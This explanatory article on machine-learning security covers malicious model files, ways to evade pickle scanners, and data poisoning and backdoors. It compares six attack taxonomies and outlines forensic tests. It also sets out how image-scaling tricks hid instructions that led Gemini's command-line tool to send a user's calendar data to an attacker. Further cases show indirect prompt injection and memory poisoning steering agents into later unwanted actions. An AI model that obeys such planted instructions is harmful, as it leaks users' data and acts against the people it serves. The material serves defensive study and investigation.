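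PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%) in that test. At this rate, it would raise about 2,400 false alarms on 9,544 harmless models. A developer who sees that many warnings will probably start ignoring them.

Scanners also miss attacks. Some malicious files pack the pickle data into an archive that PyTorch can open but the scanner can't. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners, and none could examine these files. They also found their own way to evade scanners. Pickle lets a file refer to a function by number, using a table that matches numbers to functions. A malicious file can change the table first, so the name of the dangerous function never appears where a scanner expects it. One of the three scanners missed every such file, another couldn't scan them, and the third, PickleScan, flagged them all.

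The researchers' scanner, DITTO, follows each step without running the dangerous ones. It caught all 92 malicious models in their test set and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. An independent test would be more convincing, because the researchers built the test set and included the attack they had discovered.

### Signatures, hashes and what to do afterwards

A published hash lets Tracy detect a replaced model file, but only if she gets the hash from a place the attacker can't change. A digital signature is stronger, because the creator signs the file with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key signed this exact file.

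Signing models would stop one of the attacks that Kurita and colleagues imagine, in which someone offers a poisoned copy of a well-known model from a fake mirror site. But in another of their attacks, the attacker publishes a supposedly specialised model of their own, which they could sign like anyone else. An honest creator can also sign a model without knowing that its training data was poisoned. And many people download compressed versions made by third parties, which the original signature doesn't cover because the file has changed.

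So Tracy still has to examine the model, and she should check the file before she tests the model's behaviour. The test requires her to load the file, and any malicious code in it would run then. She should check the signature, scan the file and load it on an isolated machine that holds no patient records or passwords. After that she can test how the model handles claims, including pairs that differ only in a clinic name or an unusual abbreviation.

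If she later finds a backdoor in the weights, she should take the model out of service, replace it with one from a different source, and review the claims it approved. Fine-tuning the same download again could leave the backdoor in place. If the model could use tools, as in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, she also has to check what it did with them.

If the file contained malicious code, replacing the model isn't enough, because the code has already run. It may have copied passwords or installed another program that deleting the file won't remove. The insurer should disconnect the machine, cancel every password and access key that was on it, and rebuild it from a clean copy. It should do the same for every other computer that loaded the file, even if nobody used the model there to decide a claim.

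## How do the main taxonomies classify these attacks?

Researchers and security organisations have published several taxonomies, which sort attacks by different properties. Two people can therefore agree about what an attacker did and still classify it differently. For example, if Tracy asks a security colleague what to call the backdoored model she downloaded, the answer will depend on which taxonomy the colleague learned.

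### The older schemes

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues published an early and influential taxonomy in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006) and developed it in *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010). It classifies attacks by influence, violation and specificity. An attack has causative influence if it uses the training data to change what the model learns, and exploratory influence if it exploits the trained model without affecting training. The violation is of integrity or availability, and specificity ranges from targeted to indiscriminate.

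If specificity has only two values, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. The claimant who edited a false claim until its score fell from 5.3 to 4.9 made a targeted, exploratory attack on integrity. The attacker who planted ten claims in Tracy's table made a causative attack. Whether it was also targeted depends on what the attacker wanted, because the higher cut-off let through other people's claims too.

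The vocabulary has partly survived. OWASP's *Development-time threats* gives "causative attacks" as another name for data poisoning.

In their 2019 column, McGraw and his colleagues at BIML classify attacks by which part of the system the attacker targets (the input, the training data or the model) and whether the attacker manipulates or extracts it, which gives six classes. The three manipulation classes correspond to x, D and θ in Tracy's system, so an engineer who knows what the attacker changed can usually identify the class at once. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, still uses BIML's names alongside OWASP's.

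*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), written by Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues for Microsoft, is meant to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers common names for the ways that learning systems fail. It lists eleven intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and six unintended ones, such as a model receiving data unlike anything it was trained on. The second list is useful to someone in Tracy's position, who has a wrong payment and doesn't yet know whether there was an attacker.

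For each intentional failure, Kumar and colleagues also note whether the attacker violates the traditional idea of access or authorisation, on which many computer-crime laws depend. They answer "yes" for tampering with a model on its way to the victim. They answer "no" for attacks such as a carefully worded insurance claim, because the claimant uses the insurer's form just as any customer may. None of the other five schemes uses this legal distinction to classify attacks.

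### NIST, MITRE and OWASP

The scheme by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST is the most detailed of the six. They first separate predictive systems, such as Tracy's classifier, from generative ones, such as chatbots. Then they classify an attack by the stage at which it occurs, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker knows and can control.

For predictive systems, they list six attacker capabilities. The first four are control over the training data, the model, the inputs at deployment and the source code. The fifth is query access. The sixth, "label limit", is actually the restriction that defines clean-label poisoning. For generative systems, they add "resource control", the ability to change a document or web page that the system will fetch.

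Their index gives every class a number, and its top level has five branches: availability, integrity, privacy, misuse and supply chain. The first four are things an attacker might want to achieve. The fifth is a way of reaching the victim, so an attack can belong to the supply-chain branch and to one of the others as well. Anyone who copies these numbers into an incident report should also look for corrections. In June 2025, NIST announced an error on page x of the document, which is the page that holds most of the index. (Vassilev and colleagues had published this edition in March 2025.)

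MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains a catalogue called ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of adversary tactics, techniques and mitigations. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system, and a technique is a method of achieving it. ATLAS therefore classifies an incident as a sequence of techniques instead of giving it one label. Someone who publishes a rigged model, waits for Tracy to load it and then files a claim containing the trigger has used at least three techniques.

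ATLAS changes quickly. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 15 tactics and 66 techniques. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a page by the security vendor Vectra AI, counts 16 tactics and 84 techniques by that November and reports more additions in February 2026. The September version also introduced a field for the strength of the evidence for a technique. Its lowest grade, "feasible", is for techniques that have worked in research or academic settings. This is useful because the other schemes list attacks tried only in a laboratory the same way as attacks that criminals use.

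OWASP's *AI Security Overview* sorts threats by where they enter, separating threats during development, threats through the model's input, and other threats while the system is running. A more detailed matrix arranges them by the asset the attacker harms, the affected property of that asset, and the attack surface. OWASP limits this work to assets specific to AI and refers readers to other resources for other assets.

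### Six attacks in six schemes

The table classifies six attacks under each of these schemes. It assumes the flipped labels are meant to get one kind of false claim approved and the hidden instruction is meant to change a model's answer. Where a scheme is older than the attack, the table gives the nearest class. The last row covers malformed-input attacks under Bhuiyan and Rahman's wide definition.

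| Attack | Barreno and colleagues | BIML | Microsoft (2019) | Vassilev and colleagues | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed image | Exploratory, integrity | Input manipulation | Perturbation attack | Evasion | Craft Adversarial Data; Evade AI Model | Input threat: evasion |
| Image file that crashes a decoder | No clear place | No clear place | Exploiting software dependencies | Out of scope | Exploit Public-Facing Application; Denial of AI Service | Generic runtime threat |
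| Flipped labels | Causative, integrity | Training data manipulation | Poisoning attack | Targeted poisoning | Poison Training Data | Development-time threat: data poisoning |
| Downloaded weights with a backdoor | Nearest: causative, integrity | Model manipulation | Backdoor, or supply-chain attack | Supply-chain model poisoning | AI Supply Chain Compromise; Manipulate AI Model | Supply-chain model poisoning, or data poisoning |
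| Model file that runs code | No clear place | No clear place | Nearest: supply-chain attack | Unclear | User Execution: Unsafe AI Artifacts | Generic development and supply-chain threat |
| Instruction hidden in a retrieved document | Exploratory, integrity | Input manipulation | Nearest: perturbation attack | Indirect prompt injection | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect; RAG Poisoning | Indirect prompt injection |
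| Malformed-input attack | Causative and exploratory | All three kinds of manipulation | At least four classes | At least four classes | Techniques from several tactics | Input and development-time threats |

### Where they agree, more or less

Perturbed images are the easiest case to classify. The main taxonomies all treat them as attacks on a trained model through its input, though Kumar and colleagues have a separate class for physical objects, such as an altered road sign.

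Even so, "evasion" covers more than pictures with tiny calculated changes. It also covers inputs that are not slightly altered versions of an original photograph, such as a person in a mask. Vassilev and colleagues give the real-world example of people who tried to fool the identity service ID.me with masks, deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. The company found more than 80,000 such attempts in the second half of 2020.

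In a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector was unsure about. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. An investigator who takes "evasion" to mean only gradient-based changes would miss attacks like these.

The schemes also classify label flipping as an attack on training, but they define "targeted" differently. For Vassilev and colleagues, targeted poisoning changes the answers for a few chosen samples, which the attacker doesn't have to alter at inference. They classify backdoors separately because the attacker has to put a trigger in the input. OWASP uses "targeted data poisoning", or "backdoor", for any poisoning that takes effect on specific inputs. It calls all other poisoning "sabotage", which harms the answers to ordinary inputs.

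Suppose an attacker relabels fraudulent claims from one real clinic as genuine, so that an extended version of Tracy's classifier learns to trust that clinic. The attacker then doesn't need to change the clinic's later claims. Vassilev and colleagues would call this targeted poisoning but not a backdoor, while under OWASP's terms it is both. A security team that reads "targeted poisoning" in someone else's report therefore can't tell from the name whether to search for a trigger.

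The NIST document uses "data poisoning" broadly in its text, to cover poisoning for any purpose, but more narrowly in its index for predictive systems. There, the "data poisoning" entry appears only under availability, and poisoning meant to cause a specific wrong answer has separate entries.

Code numbers are no less ambiguous than names. LLM05 means supply-chain vulnerabilities in the list of threats that RAND uses, but data and model poisoning in the 2026 list that OWASP cites. A report that gives the code without the year could refer to either.

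### The downloaded weights

Barreno and colleagues define causative attacks by control over training data, a definition that only loosely fits a backdoor in a downloaded model. The attacker may have trained the model on poisoned examples, but in a training run that didn't involve the victim. Or the attacker may have changed the parameters directly, as Kurita and colleagues did when they overwrote the embeddings of their trigger words. "Causative" is still the nearest class, because the attack changes θ and the change persists for every later input.

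Kumar and colleagues classify these failures by who planted the backdoor. They call the failure a backdoor if the model's provider planted it, and an attack on the supply chain if someone else tampered with an honest provider's model while the victim was downloading it.

OWASP also has two possible classes but divides them differently. It counts changing the data at a supplier that trains and then delivers a model as a form of data poisoning. Its class for supply-chain model poisoning covers supplied models that an attacker has manipulated. The same backdoor in a supplied model could fall under either class, depending on whether someone corrupted the supplier's dataset or the finished weights.

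Tracy has only the file, so she may never find out which of these happened. She can still use Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, under which a maliciously designed model from a third party counts as supply-chain model poisoning, however its maker produced it. This makes their taxonomy the most practical one for this case, at least until the supplier starts its own investigation.

### Attacks on ordinary software

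An image file that crashes a decoder does not fit well in taxonomies that define attacks by their effect on the model's output. Barreno and colleagues describe availability attacks as causing large numbers of classification errors, and BIML's input manipulation class requires a wrong output, but a crashed program produces no output. Kumar and colleagues have a suitable class, which covers attackers who use traditional software exploits against a learning system.

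Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform around the model to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. This is reasonable, since those taxonomies already cover attacks that crash file readers, but it separates attacks that look the same to the people running the system, who see a server that has stopped answering. An input that makes a neural network do an unusually long calculation is an energy-latency attack, which has its own number in the index, but the sound file that made NumPy hang in the work by Xiao and colleagues has no number.

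OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* draws the same boundary and gives a break-in to an application's user database as an example of what lies outside it. OWASP's matrix at least has a row for generic runtime threats, so someone searching it will learn they need another catalogue.

The portrait that Stevens and colleagues made, which OpenCV decoded incorrectly, is harder to classify. It fits OWASP's description of evasion because it is a crafted input that causes a wrong decision, but the fix is a software patch.

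The NIST scheme is ambiguous about whether it covers a model file that runs code. If attacks that resemble traditional cybersecurity attacks are out of scope, a file that steals passwords as it loads should be too. Yet Vassilev and colleagues write that supply-chain model poisoning can happen when suppliers' models are "poisoned with malicious code". Their example is an attacker who manipulates the randomness used in training so that the model does worse on certain classes. This suggests they mean code that changes what the model learns or does, which would exclude the password-stealing file, but their wording could also include it.

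OWASP deals with unsafe model files mainly in its advice on suppliers. For models from less trusted sources, it recommends checking the format, scanning for suspicious instructions and testing the model in isolation. ATLAS covers these files most directly because its entries describe what the attacker does. It counts getting a victim to open an unsafe file as a technique, whether or not the model inside gives correct answers.

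### Documents that give orders and documents that lie

The schemes of Barreno and colleagues and of BIML are older than today's language-model assistants, but a hidden instruction fits both fairly well. It reaches a finished model as part of the input, so it is exploratory in the first scheme and input manipulation in the second. Kumar and colleagues have no such broad class for inputs, but they list "reprogramming", in which someone gets a system to do a task it wasn't made for. A hijacked assistant resembles a reprogrammed system in some respects.

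Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy, because the same method can stop a service, corrupt its answers or leak its data. They consider it an attack by a third party who controls a resource, and note that the victim is often the system's user. This distinguishes it from direct prompting attacks, where the user is the attacker.

The taxonomies disagree when the planted document contains no instruction. Suppose the insurer's language model looks up its policy documents before deciding a claim. An attacker could plant a page that tells the model to approve the claim, or a page stating falsely that a certain treatment is always covered. Vassilev and colleagues classify both as indirect prompt injection, with "knowledge base poisoning" as one of its techniques. OWASP calls the planted instruction an indirect prompt injection and the false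 statement data poisoning of the retrieval corpus. A third, broader class covers attackers who forge a page's date or source, without changing its text, so that the system retrieves or trusts it more.

OWASP extends data poisoning to retrieved documents on the grounds that they, like training data, shape what the model does and therefore need the same protection. It applies this idea inconsistently. Its page on development-time threats includes data for in-context learning, which the system adds to the model's input, while the row in its matrix mentions only training and fine-tuning data. Attacks through retrieved documents never change the model's parameters θ, so calling them "data poisoning" makes it easy to assume, wrongly, that the insurer needs to retrain its model.

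### Where "malformed-input attack" fits

Under the narrow definition, malformed-input attacks include perturbed images and hidden instructions, and are close to BIML's category of input manipulation. The NIST scheme classifies perturbed images as evasion and hidden instructions as indirect prompt injection.

The wide definition covers four of the six attacks: the perturbed image, the flipped labels, the backdoored weights and the hidden instruction. It excludes the crash, and it covers code in a model file only if the code changes the system's output. The four attacks include both causative and exploratory attacks, and both development and input attacks in OWASP's terms. They span at least four NIST classes and at least four Microsoft classes, if both possible classes for the backdoored weights count.

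The wide definition most closely matches BIML's scheme, where it covers all three kinds of manipulation and no kind of extraction. McGraw and colleagues already had a less misleading name for the whole group, "manipulation", and more specific names for its members. The wide term therefore works, if at all, as a heading that covers both evasion and data poisoning. Bhuiyan and Rahman use it as a category beside data poisoning, which no reading of the six schemes supports.

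Their download category is more useful than the term they gave it, because it records an external source. Suppose Tracy gets a table of old claims, a pre-trained language model and some scanned invoices from one vendor, and an attacker breaks into the vendor's server and alters all three. OWASP would classify the attacks as data poisoning, supply-chain model poisoning and evasion, with the first two under development and the third under model input. Three teams at the insurer could each investigate one attack without noticing the common cause. A list of sources would show that all three files came from the same vendor, and the insurer could also use it to identify other files to distrust.

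Some schemes partly recognise this. Vassilev and colleagues discuss both poisoned data and poisoned models in their section on generative supply chains, but their index lists only model poisoning under that branch. OWASP treats data, models, model hosting and agents' tools as having suppliers, and counts another department of the same company as a possible supplier. Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) goes further and is organised this way throughout. It treats data poisoning as a supply-chain risk, placing it first among the threats discussed under model generation.

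However, classifying attacks by source can't replace classifying them by stage. Every claim that a patient files comes from outside the insurer, so the label "external" doesn't distinguish crafted claims from others. It also doesn't show whether θ has changed, which Tracy must know before she decides whether to retrain. And an employee who edits old claims on the insurer's own server has used no external source, though every scheme in the table with a class for poisoned training data would still count the edit as poisoning.

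## How does data poisoning differ, and which attacks cross the line?

An insurance claim edited to score 4.9 leaves Tracy's classifier as it was, with parameters (2, 8) and a cut-off of 5. Ten planted training records change the parameters to (3, 8), and every later claim then meets a cut-off of 5.5. Most of the other differences between the two kinds of attack follow from this one:

| | Crafted input at inference | Data poisoning |
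|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The form or channel that ordinary users have | A way to add or change training records |
| Delay before harm | Almost none | At least until the next training run |
| Does the effect outlast the input? | No | Yes |
| Later users affected | Usually none | Anyone whose input falls where the model changed |
| Repair | Reverse the decision and make the system harder to fool | Remove the bad records and retrain |

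The delay gives the defender a chance to remove the poisoned data before it affects the model. If Tracy finds the ten planted claims before she trains, she only has to delete them. If she finds them afterwards, she also has to retrain.

A crafted input leaves no such trace in the model, but it exploits a weakness that was already there and remains afterwards. Recovering one payment makes up for that loss, but the claimant can make the same edits next month, and so can anyone who hears about them.

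### Two attacks on a radiator

In *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, McAreavey, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried both kinds of attack on the same system in people's homes. For seven weeks in early 2023, 18 people in ten English households used Squid, a heating app the researchers had built. It controlled one radiator and learned what temperature the household wanted at different energy prices. Whenever somebody changed the temperature by hand, Squid treated the change as a training example. It kept separate models for nights, mornings, weekdays, evenings and weekends.

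Each model was a straight line with two parameters:

target temperature = 22 − 0.245 × price

These are the starting values, with the temperature in °C and the price in pence per kilowatt-hour. At the study's average price of 12.5 pence, the target is about 19°C.

In the evasion attack, the researchers tripled the prices that Squid received for five hours. At 37.5 pence, the same line gives a target of about 13°C. The parameters didn't change, so the target went back up when the prices came down.

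In the poisoning attack, the researchers injected 40 false temperature changes, alternating between 7.5°C and 10°C, over 20 or 60 minutes. Under the study's update formula, a new model that received all 40 at a price of 12.5 pence would then aim for about 9°C at that price. Forty genuine corrections to 19°C would raise its target only to about 14°C. In the first phase of the study, which lasted three weeks for most households, people made about 31 temperature changes on average.

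The practical remedy was to reset the poisoned model to its starting values, which also erased whatever the household had taught it. A reset during the attack didn't work, because the remaining false changes poisoned the new model too. One participant stopped retraining Squid, partly because another attack might undo the effort. A reset didn't help against the false prices, and people had to switch the heating to manual and tell the software provider.

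McAreavey and colleagues report that the effects of poisoning lasted until the reset, while those of evasion lasted only as long as the attack. They designed the attacks themselves and did not measure how long the effects lasted in each home. The difference follows from how Squid works, so a larger sample would not make it more certain. The small sample matters more for the study's main question, whether ordinary people can use explanations of a model to diagnose an attack. Nine of the ten households came through personal networks, the energy prices were simulated, and participants knew that attacks were coming and earned £10 vouchers for diagnosing them.

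Squid is also unusually easy to repair, because each model has a known good starting point, which Tracy's classifier lacks.

Two rows of the comparison don't hold for Squid. The simulated poisoner needed only access to a household's account and the ordinary temperature control, while changing the prices would require access to a data feed that no household controls. The false prices also reached every household at once, whereas each poisoning attack affected models in one home. The number of people an attack reaches depends on how many share what the attacker changed, whether that is a price feed or a model.

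### When an input becomes training data

Squid learns from its users' commands, so a command that sets the temperature also changes how the model behaves later. Many spam filters similarly learn from messages that people mark as junk.

A simple spam filter counts how often each word appears in junk and in legitimate mail. Suppose "invoice" appears in 2 of 100 junk messages and 20 of 100 legitimate ones, so the filter treats it as a strong sign of legitimate mail. A spammer evades the filter by adding the word to 40 messages, and the recipients report all 40 as junk. After the next update, "invoice" appears in 42 of 140 junk messages, or 30%, compared with 20% of legitimate ones. The filter now treats the word as a sign of junk and may start blocking real invoices. The same messages evaded the filter and then poisoned it, whether or not the spammer intended both.

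Stern, Mason and Shepherd tested a version of this in 2004 by adding common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. But a year later, Lowd and Meek found that retraining a filter stopped all the attacks they had tried, even when the new training data contained the attackers' messages.

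In the spam example, people supply correct labels. Feedback is more dangerous when the labels come from the model's own decisions. Suppose the insurer adds every approved claim to its table as "genuine" and retrains each month. Thirty false claims with a score of 4.9 get paid. If no other claims arrive that month, the genuine centre rises from 2 to

(90 × 2 + 30 × 4.9) / 120 ≈ 2.7

and the cut-off rises from 5.0 to about 5.4. The next month, the claimant can file thirty claims that score 5.3 without editing them, and those raise the cut-off to about 5.6. Each round of evasion makes the next one easier, and the claimant never needs access to the training table.

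### Triggers and shrinking pictures

A backdoor planted through training data involves both training and inference, even without feedback, because it also needs a trigger in a later input. Blocking a suspicious input protects only that one decision, because the backdoor remains in the model's parameters.

Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, hid both halves of such an attack by exploiting how images are resized before they reach the model. Many image classifiers need pictures of a fixed size, so other software shrinks larger ones first. The simplest way to shrink a picture from 256 × 256 pixels to 32 × 32 is to keep one pixel from each 8 × 8 block and ignore the other 63. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels can make the small picture show something different while the large one still looks almost normal.

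Other scaling methods blend several pixels, so the attacker has to calculate the change. Given an innocent picture S and a target T for the small version, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ that works:

minimise ‖Δ‖² such that |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

This requires knowing the scaling method and the size of picture that the model expects, but not the model's parameters.

Quiring and Rieck used a black square in the corner of a picture as their trigger. When they altered 5% of the training pictures, the backdoor worked almost every time. It worked just as well when they hid the square in the pictures given to the finished model, whether or not they also hid it in the training pictures. They also used scaling for clean-label poisoning. A correctly labelled photograph of a cat looked normal at full size, but the small version used for training contained a faint image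 of a particular dog, so the network learned to call that dog a cat.

Two existing detection methods failed to find the hidden squares because the altered area was so small. That result may be out of date, since *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) reports methods that work significantly better than earlier ones.

The technique has since moved to language models. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures with hidden instructions that became visible only after the software around a model shrank them. One picture made Google's Gemini command-line tool, whose settings let it take such actions without asking, send a user's calendar data to an attacker. In another Google product, the user saw the full-size picture while the model received the small one. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads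 instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users the version the model receives.

*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if a model reports the hidden content at 64 × 64 pixels but not at 512 × 512.

Image scaling can hide an evasion attack if the altered image goes to a trained model, or a poisoning attack if it goes into a training set.

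### The same files used both ways

Kozák and Jureček tested whether the same files can be used for both evasion and poisoning. They added the altered Windows programs from their evasion experiments to the training data of a new malware detector. They then measured how much malware the detector caught in a standard test set when set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless programs.

The first test used files from one alteration tool at a time, in training sets of at most 2,000 files. Without poisoning, the detector caught 62.44% of malware. When altered files made up 10% of its training data, it caught between 59.58% and 63.84%, depending on the tool and whether the altered programs were harmless or malicious. Four of the 16 poisoned detectors did slightly better than the clean one.

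The most effective poison was a group of altered harmless programs. These files had fooled the detector they were made for 97.64% of the time, but adding them to a new detector's training data lowered its success by less than three percentage points.

A larger test combined files from all the tools in training sets of up to 30,000. With 10% contamination, the detector caught 83.88% of malware after training on altered harmless programs, 86.07% after training on altered malware, and 86.43% after training on both. Kozák and Jureček conclude that altered harmless programs make the stronger poison. They give no rate for a clean detector beside these three, so readers can compare the poisons but can't tell how much each one lowered detection.

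The labels may explain why the effects were small. The altered files replaced genuine files of one class, so they seem to have kept their correct labels, which made the procedure resemble adversarial training. The test set contained only ordinary files, so the results don't show whether the "poisoned" detectors got better at recognising altered ones.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The clean detector in the first test was poor, the researchers poisoned only one type of detector, and most of the tools had altered files to fool a different type. The experiment is still a useful warning against classifying an attack by the file alone. The same program can be used for evasion or poisoning, depending on whether it is given to a trained detector or added to the training data, and a program that works well for one may not work well for the other.

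### Planted documents and false memories

Some attacks last without changing any parameters. A false page among the insurer's policy documents can affect every claim for which the system retrieves it, for as long as it stays in the retrieval store. Such an attack resembles data poisoning in persistence and reach, but the repair is to delete the page and any indexed copies.

Agents can have the same problem with their own memory, where many save facts, preferences and past results for use in later sessions. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out that a prompt injection has to be present every time it takes effect, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write. Their attacks on two agent systems succeeded 50.46% of the time on average. Defences against prompt injection missed some of them, because a false fact doesn't have to look like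 an instruction.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a malicious instruction can affect an agent's later tasks through its memory. The researchers gave agents a series of tasks in areas such as banking and travel. They added one malicious instruction to something the agent read during the first task, and the attacker did nothing after that. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems, the instruction affected at least one later task in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the system. After the researchers tuned the wording for each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

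In longer series that mixed several kinds of task, the effect faded over time with four of the memory systems, but with the fifth, Letta, it still appeared in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the attack. When the memory already contained about 50 ordinary conversations, however, the attack on Letta never affected a later task, while the attack on another system, Memora, affected at least one later task in 45% of runs. An experiment that starts with an empty memory can therefore be misleading about how long an attack will last in an agent that people have used for months.

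Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because the agents sometimes wrote the malicious instruction into other notes as they worked. With the tuned wording, agents using one system, A-MEM, retrieved at least one of these later notes in 63% of the tasks where they retrieved any poisoned text. This feedback loop resembles the spam filter's, but it runs through stored text and involves no training.

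Researchers disagree about how realistic such attacks are. *MemPoison* (2026) and *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) both criticise the assumptions behind earlier work. One earlier attack required the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, so it would fail if the memory system removed duplicates. But *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports planting false memories about users in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and these memories could take effect after the malicious material was gone.

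Companies have already tried this on the public. Microsoft (2026) described "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that carry hidden instructions for the visitor's AI assistant, for example telling it to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 different instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries. These counts of attempts don't show how often the instructions changed an assistant's later recommendations.

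MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists the technique as "Memory Poisoning", according to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*. The name fits in that the effect lasts, but the model's parameters don't change.

### What changed, and for how long?

"Poisoning" can mean that an attack changed what the model learned, or only that its effect lasts. It is clearer to ask separately which state the attack changed and how long the change lasts. State here means anything the system keeps from one input to the next, such as its parameters or stored documents.

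| Attack | State changed | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Edited claim or altered picture | None | One decision, though the attacker can repeat it |
| Instruction hidden in an email | None, unless the agent saves it | Usually one session |
| False energy prices | The shared price data | Until the prices are correct again |
| Planted or relabelled training records | The training data, then the parameters | Until someone removes the records and retrains |
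| Spam or false claims that enter through feedback | None at first, then the training data and parameters | One decision at first, then as for planted records |
| Backdoor from poisoned training | The training data and parameters; the trigger changes neither | Until someone removes the records and retrains; one decision per trigger |
| Downloaded weights with a backdoor | The parameters | Until someone replaces the model |
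| Picture that changes when software shrinks it | None at inference; the training data and parameters if used for training | As for an altered picture or planted records |
| False page in a retrieval store | The store | Until someone deletes the page and its copies |
| False entry in an agent's memory | The memory | Until it fades or someone deletes it and the notes that repeat it |
| Input file that overwrites a program's working memory | The running program | Usually until a restart |
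| Model file that runs malicious code | The computer | Until someone rebuilds the machine and replaces stolen passwords |

Strictly defined, data poisoning covers the rows in which an attack changes the training data. The false page and the false memory also persist, but removing them requires searching stored text instead of retraining the model.

An attack can also move from one row to another. Suppose the insurer's language model approves false claims for a month because of a planted policy page, and the insurer then uses that month's decisions to train next year's classifier. Deleting the page stops the language model from reading it, but the new classifier will already have learned from the wrong approvals.

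## How can an investigator tell which attack occurred?

Some months later, Tracy's insurer pays another false claim. She now has better records, including the claim as the classifier received it, the model that approved it, and copies of earlier models and training tables. She can use them to test the possible explanations one by one, including that nobody attacked the system.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses "AI forensics" to mean investigating AI systems after an incident, though other writers often use the term for AI that helps with ordinary forensic work. The paper's list of possible causes includes drift and cases where a model works properly but still produces a harmful output. Tracy should consider both.

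### Five tests on one approval

Tracy first compares the claim with its source, the clinic's own record of the treatment. She scores both with a trusted copy of the preprocessing code, in case someone has tampered with the code in use. If the clinic's record scores 5.3 and the submitted claim scores 4.9, somebody changed the claim before it reached the insurer.

The investigator then replays both the submitted claim and the clinic's version on the deployed model. The model should approve the submitted claim again. If it doesn't, either the model has changed since the payment or the mistake happened elsewhere, such as in the software that sends the money. Replaying the clinic's version shows whether the edit mattered. Here it did, because the model's cut-off is 5.0 and it refuses the clinic's version at 5.3.

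The third test is to replay the submitted claim on an earlier model that Tracy has reason to trust, with a cut-off of 5.0. The table shows the results of these three tests for seven possible causes.

| Cause | Score from the clinic's record | Score of the submitted claim | Deployed cut-off | Deployed model | Trusted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered claim | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.0 | Approves | Approves |
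| Ordinary error | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 | Approves | Approves |
| Drift | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.0 | Approves | Approves |
| Poisoned training table | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.5 | Approves | Refuses |
| Honest retraining | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.5 | Approves | Refuses |
| Replaced model file | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.5 | Approves | Refuses |
| Poisoned table and altered claim | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.5 | Approves | Refuses |

An altered claim, an ordinary error and drift all look the same on replay. Only the clinic's record can reveal that a claim was altered, so an attacker who can also forge that record can make evasion look like an ordinary error. Drift is visible only across many claims. If a new billing form lowers every score by 0.4, the average for genuine claims falls from 2.0 to 1.6, whereas a single ordinary error leaves the average unchanged.

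In the last row, the attack needed changes to both the model and the claim. The trusted model refuses the submitted claim at 5.3, and the deployed model refuses the clinic's version at 5.7. A backdoor produces this pattern because it needs a changed model and a trigger in the input. If Tracy sees it, she should look closely at what the claimant added or removed.

Her fourth test is to verify the hashes of the model and the dataset. If the deployed model file doesn't match the hash she recorded after training, someone has changed or replaced it. If it does match, she checks the training table against the copy that staff approved. A mismatch means the table changed after they approved it. Matching hashes don't rule out poisoning, because the planted claims may already have been in the table when she recorded its hash.

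Finally, she retrains without a suspect batch. Suppose ten of the hundred claims labelled genuine came in one upload and each score 12. Without them, the centre of the genuine claims returns from 3 to 2 and the cut-off falls from 5.5 to 5.0, so the new model refuses the claim at 5.3. As a control, she also retrains without ten of the ordinary claims instead. That raises the cut-off to about 5.56, and the model still approves the claim.

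This is good evidence that the ten claims caused the approval, but it doesn't prove that anyone planted them. In the honest-retraining row, the insurer had added 90 real claims with a mean score of 4 from a hospital with sicker patients. Removing those claims would also bring the cut-off back to 5.0. To tell the two cases apart, Tracy has to find out who supplied the records and whether the treatments took place.

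### Why larger models give less clear answers

Tracy's two models differ only in their cut-off, but two neural networks trained on slightly different data can disagree about many inputs, even if neither dataset was poisoned. An altered picture made to fool the deployed network may therefore not fool the trusted one, which would look like poisoning even though nobody had tampered with the training data. It may also transfer and fool both. The prompt injections in the Gray Swan competition transferred between some models but not others, so an investigator can't assume either outcome.

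An investigator could learn more by comparing the deployed network with several trusted ones, such as networks retrained on the trusted data with different random starting values. If most of these networks also get the input wrong, the deployed network probably isn't unusual. If none of them does, poisoning becomes more likely, but an input tailored to the deployed network could give the same result.

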